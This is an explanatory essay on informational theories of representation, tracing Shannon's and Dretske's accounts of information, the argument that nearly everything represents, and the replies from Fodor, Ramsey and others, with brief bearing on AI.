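# Do informational theories of representation make almost everything a representer, and what follows for AI?

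## Carrying information, having it, and representing

A representation is a state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Maps, sentences and beliefs are the usual examples. Philosophers have long wanted to know what makes a physical thing, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, be about something else. One influential family of theories, called informational semantics, starts from information. Roughly, these theories hold that a state in someone's head comes to be about dogs because it carries information about dogs, much as smoke carries information about fire. They are attractive because carrying information looks like an ordinary physical relation that held long before there were minds, so a theorist who builds on it does not assume what she is trying to explain.

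Carrying information is extremely common. Tree rings carry information about the age of the tree, and the metal strip in a thermostat carries information about the temperature of the room. If that were enough for representing, nearly everything would represent, including the internal states of an AI system. Whether informational theories have this result depends a good deal on what "information" means in them, and the word has had several meanings.

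### Two kinds of meaning

Smoke and the word "fire" both mean fire, but in different ways. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. If a patient's spots mean measles, then he has measles, so it makes no sense to say that the spots meant measles but he was well. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor made a mistake and there are plenty of seats. Grice also pointed out that the conductor meant something by the rings, while nobody meant anything by the spots. What the rings mean can be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), which makes no sense for the spots.

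Grice explained non-natural meaning in terms of people's intentions. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience, and intend the audience to form that belief by recognising this intention. He compared showing a husband a photograph of another man being over-familiar with his wife to showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would raise the husband's suspicions even if he found it by accident. The drawing would persuade him only if he thought that whoever drew it meant to inform him and was not just doodling. So the drawing has non-natural meaning and the photograph does not.

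This works well enough for talk, but it relies on intentions and beliefs, which are themselves about things. Like the bus bell, thoughts can be false. Unlike the bell, they do not seem to get their meaning from anyone's convention or intention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains. An informational theorist therefore has to start from something like natural meaning, which cannot be false, and explain how it gives rise to thoughts that can be.

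### Shannon's quantity

The mathematics came from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineer's problem, which was to design equipment that could handle any message selected from a set of possible messages. Selecting one of N equally likely possibilities generates log₂ N bits, so each bit halves the possibilities. The throw of a die reduces six possibilities to one and generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits.

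When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome with probability p generates −log₂ p bits, so rarer outcomes generate more. Adams's *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of ten applicants for a job, nine of them from inside the company. If each applicant has the same chance, choosing the outsider generates about 3.3 bits, while choosing an insider generates only about 0.15.

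For a source to communicate information, something at the receiving end must depend on what happens at the source. Adams imagines a company choosing among eight equally likely candidates. It selects Susan, but a clerk mistakenly writes "Tony" on the employment forms. The selection and the name on the form each generate 3 bits, but the form's 3 bits are all noise, so the form carries no information about the selection.

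Mutual information measures how much does get through. For a source S and a receiver R it is the average reduction in uncertainty about the one that comes from knowing the other:

I(S; R) = Σ p(s, r) · log₂ [ p(s | r) / p(s) ]

The sum runs over every pair of source state s and received signal r. Suppose a lamp lights whenever a hidden die lands on an even number. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the die has six possible results, which is 2.6 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards, whether the lamp is on or off, three remain, which is 1.6 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 1 bit. It is the same in both directions, so someone who could see the die but not the lamp would also reduce their uncertainty about the lamp by 1 bit.

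Suppose a second lamp lights when the die lands on four, five or six. Its mutual information with the die is also 1 bit, but when lit it carries the information that the number is above three, while the first lamp carries the information that the number is even. Mutual information is not designed to distinguish between these contents. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, makes this point using averages. If one message carries the information that his grandmother had a stroke and another that his daughter is getting married, it makes sense to average how much information they carry, but what they carry has no average. Only a particular signal has content that can be expressed in a sentence.

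Dretske took the underlying relation from Shannon. The more conditions at one place depend lawfully on conditions at another, the more information there is at the first about the second. A phone's ringing carries information that someone has dialled its number, but none about the phone next door, even if the two always ring together by coincidence.

### Dretske's definition

Let r be a signal, s some object, F a property, and k whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Then r carries the information that s is F when

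p(s is F | r, k) = 1, while p(s is F | k) < 1.

Dretske's example is a fuel gauge. Suppose the pointer stands at a quarter. This reading carries the information that there is some fuel in the tank if, given the reading, the probability that there is some fuel is 1. If the pointer sometimes sticks at a quarter when the tank is dry, then (unless something in k rules this out) the reading does not carry that information, even on days when there is plenty of fuel. The second clause of the definition excludes what is already known. A driver who filled up a minute ago knows that there is fuel before she looks, so the reading does not carry that information for her.

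Dretske's definition includes k, the receiver's prior knowledge, because the same signal can carry more information for one receiver than for another. Suppose a chess player already knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares. If she learns that it is not on the first, the signal carries the information that it is on the second. Someone without her prior knowledge learns only that it is not on the first. Critics have objected that this is circular, since Dretske wants to explain knowledge in terms of information but here explains information in terms of knowledge. Dretske replied that k can be eliminated by applying the definition again to the prior knowledge, and so on back. Scarantino says in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015) that, as far as he knows, nobody has spelled out how this would work.

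The probabilities must also rest on a dependence that would hold in other circumstances, not merely on coincidence. Suppose a thermometer reads 72°F, and a room across town happens to be the same temperature. The thermometer carries information about its own room because it would not have read 72°F had that room been colder. It would have read 72°F even if the other room had been freezing, so it carries no information about that room.

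### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gave three arguments for this demanding definition. One is that, with a lower requirement, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is F and G, which he found unacceptable. Suppose the requirement were 0.9, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G. The signal would carry both pieces of information, but the probability that s is both F and G could be below 0.9. (If the two are independent given the signal, it is about 0.83.)

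The second argument concerns chains. Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He called this the xerox principle, since a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. With a threshold below 1, the principle can fail, because the links from A to B and from B to C can each meet the threshold while the link from A to C does not.

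Lastly, Dretske connected information with knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag. He thought that you therefore do not have the information that it is red, and that any probability threshold below 1 would break this link at an arbitrary point.

The obvious worry is that the probability never reaches 1. A gauge's spring could weaken, its wiring could corrode, or someone could tamper with it. Dretske answered that we always assess the flow of information against background conditions that we take as fixed, which he called channel conditions. Possible failures in these conditions do not count as noise. He compared this to calling a refrigerator empty even though it contains air, because air is not the sort of thing we count. If every logical possibility counted, every signal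 would be noise and communication theory would never apply.

He conceded that what we hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, and said that our concept of knowledge contains the same element. He may be right, but then the information a state carries depends partly on which possibilities we have agreed to ignore, which is a little awkward for a theory that treats information as an objective feature of the world. Channel conditions also do not cover every case. Scarantino points out that children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so a ring does not guarantee a visitor even when the wiring works.

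### Nesting, and why information cannot be false

A signal never carries just one piece of information. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that the figure is a rectangle, that it is a parallelogram, and that it is not a circle. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske described the additional information in such cases as nested in the first piece.

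Someone can believe that the doorbell is ringing without having any belief about the button, even if the ringing carries information about the button. Cohen explains in *Information and Content* that this is one reason not to equate what a state represents with what it carries information about.

Another reason is that beliefs can be false, but on Dretske's definition information can't be. If the probability that s is F, given the signal, is 1, then s is F, so no signal can carry the information that s is F when it isn't. Dretske regarded "false information" as no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Grice's natural meaning has the same feature, as does "indication", Dretske's later word for carrying information. An informational theory therefore needs something more to allow for mistakes, and Dretske appealed to a state's function.

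Dretske thought that carrying information already shows the first traces of mentality. Suppose that all the spheres in some region just happen to be plastic. A state could carry the information that an object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, just as a person could know one without knowing the other. Dretske accepted that voltmeters, thermometers and radios have these traces of mentality as well.

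### Raising and lowering probabilities

Many philosophers have thought that the strict definition leaves too little information in the world to be useful. According to *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001), most of what an animal needs to know about its environment is not available as information in this strict sense. Animals rely instead on signs that are right often enough.

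The alternative is to say that a signal carries information about a condition whenever it changes that condition's probability. In Scarantino's version r carries information about s's being F, relative to background data d, when

p(s is F | r, d) ≠ p(s is F | d).

No one needs to know the background data. Suppose a car's tank is nearly empty on one morning in ten, but on six in ten of the mornings when the low-fuel light is on. On Dretske's definition, the light does not carry the information that the tank is nearly empty. On Scarantino's, it carries quite a lot of information about this. His measure is log₂ [ p(s | r) / p(s) ], the quantity that mutual information averages, which here is log₂ (0.6 / 0.1), or about 2.6 bits. He distinguishes this from the overall support that the light gives, which is only 0.6.

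A does not carry information about B just because the two sometimes occur together. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* (2015), points out that if B occurs in 20% of the cases with A and also in 20% of the cases without it, A makes no difference to B's probability. The same is true if both figures are 70%. He also notes a disagreement over accidental correlations. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea, two other defenders of imperfect signs, require some underlying reason for the correlation to persist, while the formula that Scarantino proposed with Gualtiero Piccinini does not.

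To explain how information relates to truth on this view, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, distinguish information *that* something is so from information *about* its being so. When a child rings the doorbell and runs, the ring does not carry the information that a visitor is at the door. It does carry information about a visitor's being there, namely that there probably is one, which is why we answer the door. Scarantino and Piccinini note that Dretske also allowed information about a thing to come in degrees. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to, and much of their disagreement comes from what they want the notion to explain. Dretske's demand has a clear point in explaining knowledge, but an imperfect sign seems to be enough to explain why an animal runs from a noise.

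The looser notion has some odd consequences. Learning that a die has landed on two or three raises the probability that it landed on one or two from a third to a half, and does the same for one or three. But it lowers the probability that the die landed on one, the only number in both pairs, from a sixth to zero. Information of this kind therefore does not combine in the way Dretske wanted. A defender can reply that it was never supposed to, since it is not information *that* anything is so. Still, a very faint dependence is now enough for carrying information, which makes it harder to avoid the worry that information is everywhere.

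### Four different claims

A driver glances at the fuel gauge, sees that the tank is almost empty and pulls in at the next garage. One might make four claims about this case, and they are easy to confuse.

One is that the pointer carries information about the fuel. This claim concerns a single state and what it depends on, strictly or statistically, and it would be true even if nobody ever looked at the dashboard.

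A second claim is that a whole system has the information. The driver presumably has it, but whether the car does depends on what "has" means. Scarantino and Piccinini use the word to mean only that the information is available to the system, and they take no view on whether the system can interpret it or do anything with it. In that sense, perhaps the car has it too. Adams describes a stricter standard from the early work of Daniel Dennett, who reserved "intelligent storage" for information stored for the system itself and not merely for its users or makers. Dennett's test was whether the resulting behaviour suits the system's own needs. The car does badly on this test because the driver, not the car, does something about the fuel. Whether having information is ever more than containing a state that carries it remains in dispute, and using the word "have" should not be taken to settle the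 question.

Third, one might say that the pointer represents the fuel level. The vehicle of this representation is a physical state, here the pointer's position, and its content is how it represents things as being. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, warn that some authors apply "representation" to anything with a vehicle and a content, while others apply it only to some of these things. In the sense that matters here, a representation can be wrong. If the pointer is stuck at half when the tank is empty, it no longer carries information about the fuel in Dretske's sense. Anyone who holds that it still represents the tank as half full must say that it misrepresents the tank.

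The last claim is that someone believes that the tank is almost empty. Beliefs can be false. They are also specific, so you can believe that a man is your brother without believing that he is someone's uncle, even if he is both. Beliefs work together with desires and fears to guide what a person does; Dretske says they have "a hand on the steering wheel". A person can take in information without forming the corresponding belief. In Dretske's example, someone glances briefly around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view. The visual experience contains the information that there are 28, but the person did not count and has no such belief. A person can also believe something without the belief carrying the information that it is so. A gullible man will believe almost anything you tell him, including that there are three elephants in your back garden, so his believing it carries no information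 that they are there. Dretske would still say that he knows it if seeing the elephants caused the belief.

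## The argument that almost everything represents

Once we agree that the fuel gauge's pointer carries information about the fuel, it sounds natural to say that the gauge has information about the fuel, and then that it represents the fuel. But neither step seems to depend on anything special about gauges. A rock that has lain in the sun all day is warm in the evening, and its warmth depends on the sun. If the steps work for the gauge, it is hard to see why they shouldn't work for the rock.

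The argument has four premises:

1. To have information about something is to represent it.
2. If A affects B, then B carries information about A.
3. To carry information is to have it.
4. Something affects nearly every physical thing.

Therefore, nearly every physical thing represents something.

Philosophers call this conclusion pan-representationalism, and most who discuss it regard it as absurd. But it follows from the premises if the words keep the same meaning throughout. Premises 2 and 4 imply that nearly every physical thing carries information, in the sense that it has some state that does. Given premise 3, nearly every physical thing therefore has information, and given premise 1, it represents.

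### What speaks for the premises

Premise 4 is the hardest to deny, because light, heat and gravity reach almost everything. The only physical state that nothing affected might be the first state of the universe, if there was one.

Premise 2 fits how we find things out. Geologists learn about ancient floods from layers of silt, and detectives learn who was in a room from marks on the furniture. They can do this because effects depend on their causes, and that dependence existed before anyone used it.

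Ordinary talk supports premise 3. We say that a library has information about the history of a town, or that a hard disk has someone's bank details on it, without supposing that the library or the disk understands anything. Rejecting the premise may also lead to a regress. If having information required more than containing a state that carries it, we might imagine an inner reader who consults the state. We would then have to explain how that reader has the information, and so on. At some level, a brain also just contains states that depend on the world and on one another.

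Premise 1 is informational semantics in its simplest form. In *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), the philosopher Jerry Fodor formulated what he took to be Dretske's basic idea. Roughly, events of kind S express a property P if things with P cause events of kind S, and would do so in other circumstances too. This puts no limit on what S can be, so it could be a pattern of firing in a brain or the warmth of a rock.

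The theorist could add that S must be a symbol, or that something must understand it, but this would presuppose what the theory is meant to explain. According to Cohen, any such theory must explain content without mentioning belief, truth or content. So the theorist has to find a difference between rocks and brains that she can describe without such words, rather than just saying that rocks obviously don't interpret anything.

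### A rock in the sun

The rock gives us a way to test premise 2. Suppose that the sun shines on half of all days. After a sunny day, the rock is warm in the evening with probability 0.9. After a sunless day the probability is 0.2, because a hot wind or a campfire sometimes warms it instead. Over a hundred days, we should expect the following numbers:

| | Rock warm in the evening | Rock cold in the evening |
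|---|---|---|
| Sun | 45 | 5 |
| No sun | 10 | 40 |

Someone who knows these figures but has not yet touched the rock has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the sun shone. If she finds that the rock is warm, the probability of sun rises to 45/55, or about 0.82, and about 0.68 bits of uncertainty remain. If she finds that it is cold, the probability of sun falls to 5/45, or about 0.11, and about 0.50 bits remain. The rock is warm on 55 evenings in a hundred, so the average uncertainty that remains is

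0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60 bits.

The mutual information between the sun and the rock's temperature is therefore about 0.40 bits. It would be 1 bit if the rock were warm after every sunny day and cold after every day that wasn't sunny.

On looser definitions of information, which require only a change in probability, the warmth carries information about the sun. Dretske's strict definition requires a probability of 1. The warmth doesn't meet it, because the probability that the sun shone given a warm rock is only 0.82. A cold rock doesn't carry the information that the sun didn't shine either, because that probability is only about 0.89. So two variables can share a fair amount of mutual information even if no value of one carries, in Dretske's sense, the information that the other has a particular value.

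Dretske's definition makes premise 2 false, because the sun affected the rock but the rock does not carry the information that the sun shone. However, the worry returns with disjunctive information. Suppose that only sun, a hot wind or a fire can leave the rock warm by evening, and that on some days there is none of these. Given that the rock is warm, the probability that there was sun, a hot wind or a fire is 1. Without conditioning on the warmth, that probability is less than 1. The warmth therefore carries this disjunctive information even on the strict definition.

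Dretske's definition has the same result for brains. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, describes someone who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. When the unit in her head we would like to call "cow" becomes active, it carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse. If she can also mistake other animals for cows, the information must include those animals too. A stricter definition of information thus makes the information a state carries less specific, but the state still carries some.

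Excluding disjunctions would probably not stop the rock's warmth from carrying information. "Sun or hot wind or fire" is an odd condition, and laws of nature may connect only more natural ones, but the warmth also carries the information that something heated the rock, which is an ordinary condition. Excluding disjunctions would also exclude too much, because many states in our heads are in the same position as the "cow" unit. If the rock's warmth carries no information for this reason, it is not clear that a perception of a cow carries any either.

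Dretske's channel conditions make it even easier for a rock to carry information. A rock might sit on a remote plateau where nobody lights fires and the wind is always cold. If we can take these facts as fixed, as we take a gauge's wiring as fixed, then the rock's warmth carries the information that the sun shone.

Premise 2 has exceptions. A third rock, beside a hot spring, might be warm nine evenings in ten whether or not there was sun. On a given day the sun may well have heated it, but the mutual information between sun and warmth is zero. Chediak (2017), in *Uma análise crítica da teleosemântica informacional de Fred Dretske*, notes that one event can cause another without the effect carrying information about it. She also notes that one event can carry information about another without causing it or being caused by it, when a third event causes both. A falling barometer, for example,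 carries information about a coming storm, though neither causes the other.

These exceptions don't help much, because the argument needs only the weaker premise that anything affected by something else carries information about something. A thing would carry no information only if all its states would have been the same whatever had happened. Even the rock by the spring has scratches, a position and an exact temperature, and it's hard to believe that none of these depends on anything.

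### Two ways of having information

The argument looks much weaker once we ask what "have" means in premises 1 and 3.

On one reading, a thing has information if it contains a state that carries that information. Premise 3 is then true by definition, but premise 1 amounts to the claim that anything containing a state that depends on the sun represents the sun. This is what we were wondering about, and nothing in the argument supports it. Premise 1 seemed plausible because we were thinking of drivers and spies, who do much more with information than contain it.

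There is also reason to think that premise 1 is false on this reading, because a representation can be wrong. Suppose that there was no sun today and a campfire warmed the rock. On Dretske's definition, the warmth never carried the information that the sun shone, only that there was sun or a hot wind or a fire, and there was a fire. On the looser definitions, the warmth only had to make sun more probable, and it did. So the warmth is not mistaken on any of these definitions. It would be mistaken only if it were supposed to occur with the sun, and none of the definitions says what the warmth is supposed to occur with.

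The other possibility is that a system has information only if the system can use it. Premise 1 is more attractive on this reading, but premise 3 fails. The rock contains a state, its warmth, that carries information about the sun, but the rock can't use that information. A lizard looking for somewhere to lie could use the warmth, and so could a hiker wondering what the weather had been like, but then the lizard or the hiker has the information, not the rock.

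Use has to mean more than having an effect. The warmth makes the rock expand and melts the frost on top, and a defender of the argument might count these effects as use. But if any effect counts as use, then everything uses all its states, and we are back with the first reading. A stricter definition could require, for example, that the state has its effect because of the information it carries.

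The rock differs from a thermostat in why its effect occurs at all. An engineer connected the thermostat's metal strip to the boiler because the strip's bending depends on the temperature of the room, and nothing similar explains why warm rocks expand. The difference doesn't show up on any one occasion. The rock would expand just as much if a fire had warmed it, so its link with the sun makes no difference to the expansion. Likewise, if you hold an ice cube against the thermostat's strip in a hot room, the strip bends and switches on the boiler as usual.

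The word "use" also covers more cases than some people would like. Chediak discusses how plants grow towards the light. A hormone, auxin, collects on the dark side of the stem and makes the cells there lengthen, which bends the plant towards the light. A state of the plant thus depends on the direction of the light and guides what the plant does. Chediak points out that a plant can satisfy this sort of condition, though very few philosophers would credit it with cognition. So the second reading excludes the rock, but it does not settle where between the rock and the hiker representation begins.

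Other words encourage the same confusion between carrying information and having it. Saying that a signal "tells" or "informs" suggests that someone learns something. Rupert complains that Ramsey, a critic of informational theories, repeatedly relies on the idea that information should tell someone something, although Dretske had carefully defined the information relation without requiring anyone to be told.

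So the argument fails as it stands, because no single meaning of "have" makes premises 1 and 3 both plausible. A critic can repair it by replacing both with the premise that to carry information about something is to represent it. This version avoids the word "have", so it doesn't equivocate, and it is a serious problem for anyone who accepts the new premise. Dretske did not accept it, because he thought that representations, unlike information, can be false. He and other informational theorists therefore have to add something that brains have and rocks lack, and describe it without using words like "meaning".

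### Three results that might count as trivial

The complaint that informational theories make representation trivial can mean that everything represents something, that each thing represents indefinitely many things, or that calling a state a representation explains nothing.

The argument about the rock concludes that everything represents something. This matters most to people who use representation to distinguish minds from everything else. A psychologist who says that the brain differs from the liver because it represents the world is wrong if livers represent it too. And if everything represents something, finding representations inside an AI system would not be a discovery.

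On its own, though, this result may not be a serious problem. Everything physical has energy, and energy still explains a great deal because things have different amounts of it. Similarly, perhaps everything represents, and the interesting differences are in what each thing represents.

That suggestion won't help if each thing represents indefinitely many things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on atmospheric pressure as well as temperature, and people could use it to measure either. When someone sees a dog, the resulting brain state depends on the dog, the pattern of light on her retina, and every stage in between. Some conditions cannot occur separately. Cohen recalls Quine's example of a linguist who hears the unfamiliar word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. Undetached rabbit parts are present on exactly the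 same occasions, so the linguist cannot tell from the correlation which of them the word means.

This matters to anyone who wants to explain particular thoughts and actions. In Rupert's example, a person crosses the barn to get a milking stool rather than a saddle. We want to explain this by saying that she thought there was a cow there. If her state represents a cow, a cow or a horse, a pattern of light and many other things, we lose that explanation. We also lose the possibility of error, because a state that represents a cow or a horse is not mistaken when a horse causes it, and we can always add the next cause to the list. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

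Even if rocks represented nothing, we would still need to explain which of the many pieces of information a state carries is its content, and solving that problem might not stop rocks from counting as representers. In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state's content is the information it carries that is not nested in any other information it carries. On this rule, the sound of a doorbell is about the bell and not the button. But the rule does not exclude a warm rock, because its warmth may also carry one piece of information in which the rest are nested. Cohen adds that the rule can exclude too much. If two conditions necessarily go together, the information about each is nested in the information about the other, so neither is the state's content.

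Finally, even if only brains represent and each state has exactly one content, that content might play no part in explaining what the state does. Dretske's example, which Rupert retells, is an opera singer whose note breaks a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Similarly, suppose that a current closes a relay, which starts a motor. We could say that the relay represents the current, but an engineer who already knows what closes the relay and what the relay starts would learn nothing from this. The problem matters most to cognitive scientists, because they use representations to explain behaviour and want the explanations to be more than a colourful way of describing causes.

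(Another argument, which turns on how freely we can assign symbols to physical states, concludes that any physical system computes anything. It needs no premise about information.)

### Who has pressed the worry

Fodor defended an informational theory but saw the problem. In 1990 he wrote, "Information is ubiquitous but not robust; meaning is robust but not ubiquitous." By "robust" he meant that a symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it. A thought about horses is still about horses even if a saddle in a shop window prompted it.

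In his own theory, Fodor tried to explain robustness by the way some causal connections depend on others. Suppose cows cause people to think "cow", and on dark nights horses do too. Horses have this effect only because cows do, since people mistake the horses for cows. Cows would still have it if horses did not. Fodor thought this one-way dependence was why "cow" means cow, and not cow or horse.

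He applied the idea to the word "smoke". Fires make smoke, and smoke makes people say "smoke", so the word carries information about fire. He argued that it doesn't mean fire, because fires would stop prompting the word if smoke stopped prompting it, while smoke would still prompt the word even if it no longer came from fires. This seems right about the word, but pan-representationalists are asking about the smoke itself, which should not mean anything. Fodor's best answer is presumably that smoke is not robust. Smoke machines also make smoke, and they would do so even if fires didn't.

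This answer works only if one-way dependence of the right kind never occurs where there is no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Pavlov's dogs, which salivate at a bell only because they salivate at food. Nobody thinks the saliva means food. Fodor excluded such cases by requiring that the dependence hold at a single time. Once a dog has been trained, the bell would presumably keep making it salivate for a while even if food no longer did.

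William Seager argued in *Fodor's Theory of Content* (1993) that the theory must do two things and does neither. It must pick out the right cause from the many that help to produce a token, and it must avoid "the absurdity of everything's being literally meaningful". These requirements correspond to two of the complaints above, that each thing represents too much and that everything represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Seager was also among those who suspected that Fodor had assumed what he was trying to explain. The obvious explanation for why foxes cause a certain brain state only because dogs do is that the state already means dog, but Fodor could not use it because his theory was supposed to explain how the state gets that meaning.

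William Ramsey moved the discussion from meaning to explanation. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asked what a state must do to work as a representation, and argued that being a reliable effect of something is not enough. *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Gualtiero Piccinini's review of the book on the Brains Blog, led to an exchange in which one reader asked whether counting relay switches and other mere links in causal chains as representations would lead to pan-representationalism. Eric Thomson replied that nobody thinks just any causal link is enough. A fulcrum is a causal link between two forces, and Dretske did not even want thermometers to have semantic content.

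Ramsey then said that many people had read his book as an attack on representation, but that he was trying to defend it from "a sort of creeping deflationism" on which virtually everything is a representational system. In his view, philosophers had spent too much time on what gives a representation its content and too little on what makes something function as a representation. Thomson seems to be right that no prominent theorist accepts all causal links as representations. But this doesn't answer Ramsey, who thought that the conditions these theorists add fail to exclude things that aren't representations.

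Rupert takes a more relaxed view. He grants that the relations on which informational theories rely "permeate nature", but denies that representations must do so too, though he says that arguing this point is not his main purpose. He wants to explain only mental representation, and his account is compatible both with the view that everything represents and with the view that there is no general kind called representation. If he is right, a cognitive scientist can leave open whether rocks represent. She still needs a reason to think that the contents of mental representations explain behaviour, and Rupert concentrates on providing one.

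### Which premise each reply rejects

Few people would reject premise 4, but premise 2 attracts more opposition. One reply is to raise the standard for carrying information, but this achieves little because the rock would still carry disjunctive information. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny that any part of the world indicates another. Rupert responds that a theorist can stipulate what she means by indication, as Dretske did with probabilities, and then see whether the relation helps to explain anything. He seems right about this, since the rock's warmth depends on the sun whatever we call the dependence. A better objection is that this kind of dependence never amounts to content, but that challenges premise 1 instead.

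Someone who rejects premise 3 says that the rock carries information without having it. This distinction is natural, but it requires an account of what it takes to have information, and the plants show that appealing to use will not settle every case.

Most informational theorists reject premise 1, at least when "having" means only containing a state that carries information, but they disagree about what else representation requires. Dretske added that a representation has the function of carrying certain information. Chediak thinks this separates systems that represent from systems that merely carry information, though she doubts it can fix the exact contents of beliefs. Fodor added his one-way dependence. Ramsey requires that a state do the job of a representation, and Rupert appeals to the role a state plays in a system capable of intelligent behaviour. These additions address different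 problems. Requiring a function might rule out the rock but still leave it unclear whether someone's brain state represents a cow or a cow-shaped patch of light.

One can also accept the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. On this view the rock does represent, in an undemanding sense, and the important differences are between kinds of representation. Chediak is open to such a broad notion as long as we distinguish the kinds, as Dretske did in his later work. Anyone who accepts this view must still explain how a rock differs from a rabbit, without saying that only the rabbit represents the world.

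## Dretske's answer that representations have the function of carrying information

Dretske spent much of the 1980s trying to explain what makes a rabbit, but not a rock, a representer. In 1981 he looked for the difference in how a system processes information and in what it has learned. From 1986 he relied on functions. On the later view, a representation is a state that has the function of carrying certain information. It can be wrong because it can fail to perform that function, but the rock's warmth can't be wrong because nothing gave it a function.

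### Losing information

Dretske's early answer granted voltmeters and thermometers a low degree of intentionality, the philosopher's word for being about something, so it drew no sharp line between minds and instruments. According to Dretske, people differ from instruments in what they do with the information they receive, and in particular in discarding most of it, which he called digitalisation.

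A picture of an apple and the sentence "That is an apple" both carry the information that it is an apple, but the picture also carries information about the apple's shape and colour. Dretske said that the picture carries the information that it is an apple in analog form and the sentence carries it in digital form. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if this is the most specific information it carries about s. Seeing an apple differs from believing that it is an apple in the same way, because the visual experience also carries information about the apple's colour, size and surroundings, which the belief leaves out.

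A person can therefore see a duck without recognising it as a duck. Dretske guessed that a two-year-old's experience is as rich as an adult's, but that she lacks the ability to form reliable beliefs from it. He took the same view of computers. To recognise the letter A, a program must end up in the same state whether the A is large or small, upright or tilted, so it must discard the information about size and angle.

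This does not obviously exclude simple devices. The metal strip in a thermostat bends gradually as the temperature changes, but the switch it operates is either open or closed. The switch loses the exact temperature and keeps only the information that the room is colder than the setting, which looks like digitalisation on a very small scale. Dretske claimed only that a system must discard information before anything cognitive happens, so he could say that cognition also requires something that a thermostat lacks.

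### Orders of intentionality

Comparing the thermostat's states with beliefs shows what is missing. Beliefs distinguish between conditions that always go together, and in his 1981 book Dretske ranked contents by how well they do this. He called the ranks orders of intentionality. At each order, a state has the content that s is F without having the content that s is G, even though everything that is F is also G.

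| Order | Why everything that is F is also G | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Coincidence | All the spheres in some region happen to be plastic |
| Second | A law of nature | Water contains oxygen atoms |
| Third | Logic or definition | Squares are rectangles |

Dretske attributed first-order intentionality to thermometers because anything that carries information has it. A signal that carries the information that a cup contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, but a child can believe that there is water in her cup without believing anything about oxygen.

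Digitalisation makes content more specific. If a state's content is only the information it carries in digital form, the state can represent a figure as a square without representing it as a rectangle. But this doesn't make error possible, because information in digital form can't be false either. Dretske appealed to learning to allow for false beliefs.

### The learning period

When we teach a child what a bird is, we show her birds and other things and correct her mistakes. Eventually she develops a type of internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered another instance of that type. The instance doesn't carry the information that something is a bird, but it belongs to a type that developed to carry it. Dretske therefore said that she falsely represents the aeroplane as a bird. He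 compared this to a map, on which blue ink means water even where a careless mapmaker has used it for dry land.

Dretske thought learning could also explain why a child who is shown samples of water forms a concept of water rather than oxygen, even though every sample also carries information about oxygen atoms. He said she responds to those properties of the samples that carry information about water. We can check this by showing her rust, which also contains oxygen but which she won't call water.

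In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) called the appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". One difficulty is that learning has no clear end, so it is hard to say when a child's mistakes stop being part of her training and start counting as false representations. Another is that states an animal is born with could never be false, since it didn't learn them.

His main objection was that the appeal fails even if we know exactly when learning ended. To adapt his example, which used letters, suppose a girl learns to recognise cows in daylight and makes no mistakes. A month after her training ends, she sees a horse on a dark night and her "cow" state occurs. Dretske wants to say that this state is false. But if she had met a horse on a dark night during training, the same state would presumably have occurred. For Dretske, information depends on what would happen as well as on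 what does happen. So even during training, her state carried only the information that there was either a cow or a horse on a dark night. If that is also its content, the state is true when she sees the horse.

This is the disjunction problem again. Dretske could not ignore what would have happened in training, because Fodor found that he relied on such facts elsewhere. Suppose a planet has two liquids that seem alike, and someone there learns the word "water" from samples of only one. Dretske held that her "water" beliefs are about either liquid, because the other liquid would have prompted the same response.

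Perhaps a teacher would have corrected the girl if she had called the horse a cow. Fodor considered this reply but thought Dretske would not want it, because it makes the content depend on the teacher's intention to reward "cow" only for cows, and intentions are among the things the theory is supposed to explain. Dretske's later theory relies on correction that doesn't need a teacher. For example, an animal that mistakes a pebble for a seed gets nothing to eat, and nobody has to intend this.

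### A function to indicate

Fodor also considered the idea that a state represents whatever causes it in normal conditions. This sounds right for a voltmeter because we know what voltmeters are for. If its terminals are corroded and it reads zero, we say that the reading is wrong, not that it means "no voltage or corroded terminals". But the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies slightly with both the air temperature and the warmth of its owner's body, and nothing makes one of these the thing it represents and the other a background condition.

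Tree rings are like the coin. Wood-boring insects might leave marks that look like extra rings, which raises the question of whether the rings then misrepresent the tree's age. Fodor thought they would if Mother Nature had made the rings as a calendar and added one by mistake. But the rings have no function, so they represent the tree's age only through the interests of people who count them. Fodor concluded that we should give up hope of a single theory that covers both tree rings and beliefs, which should reassure anyone worried about pan-representationalism.

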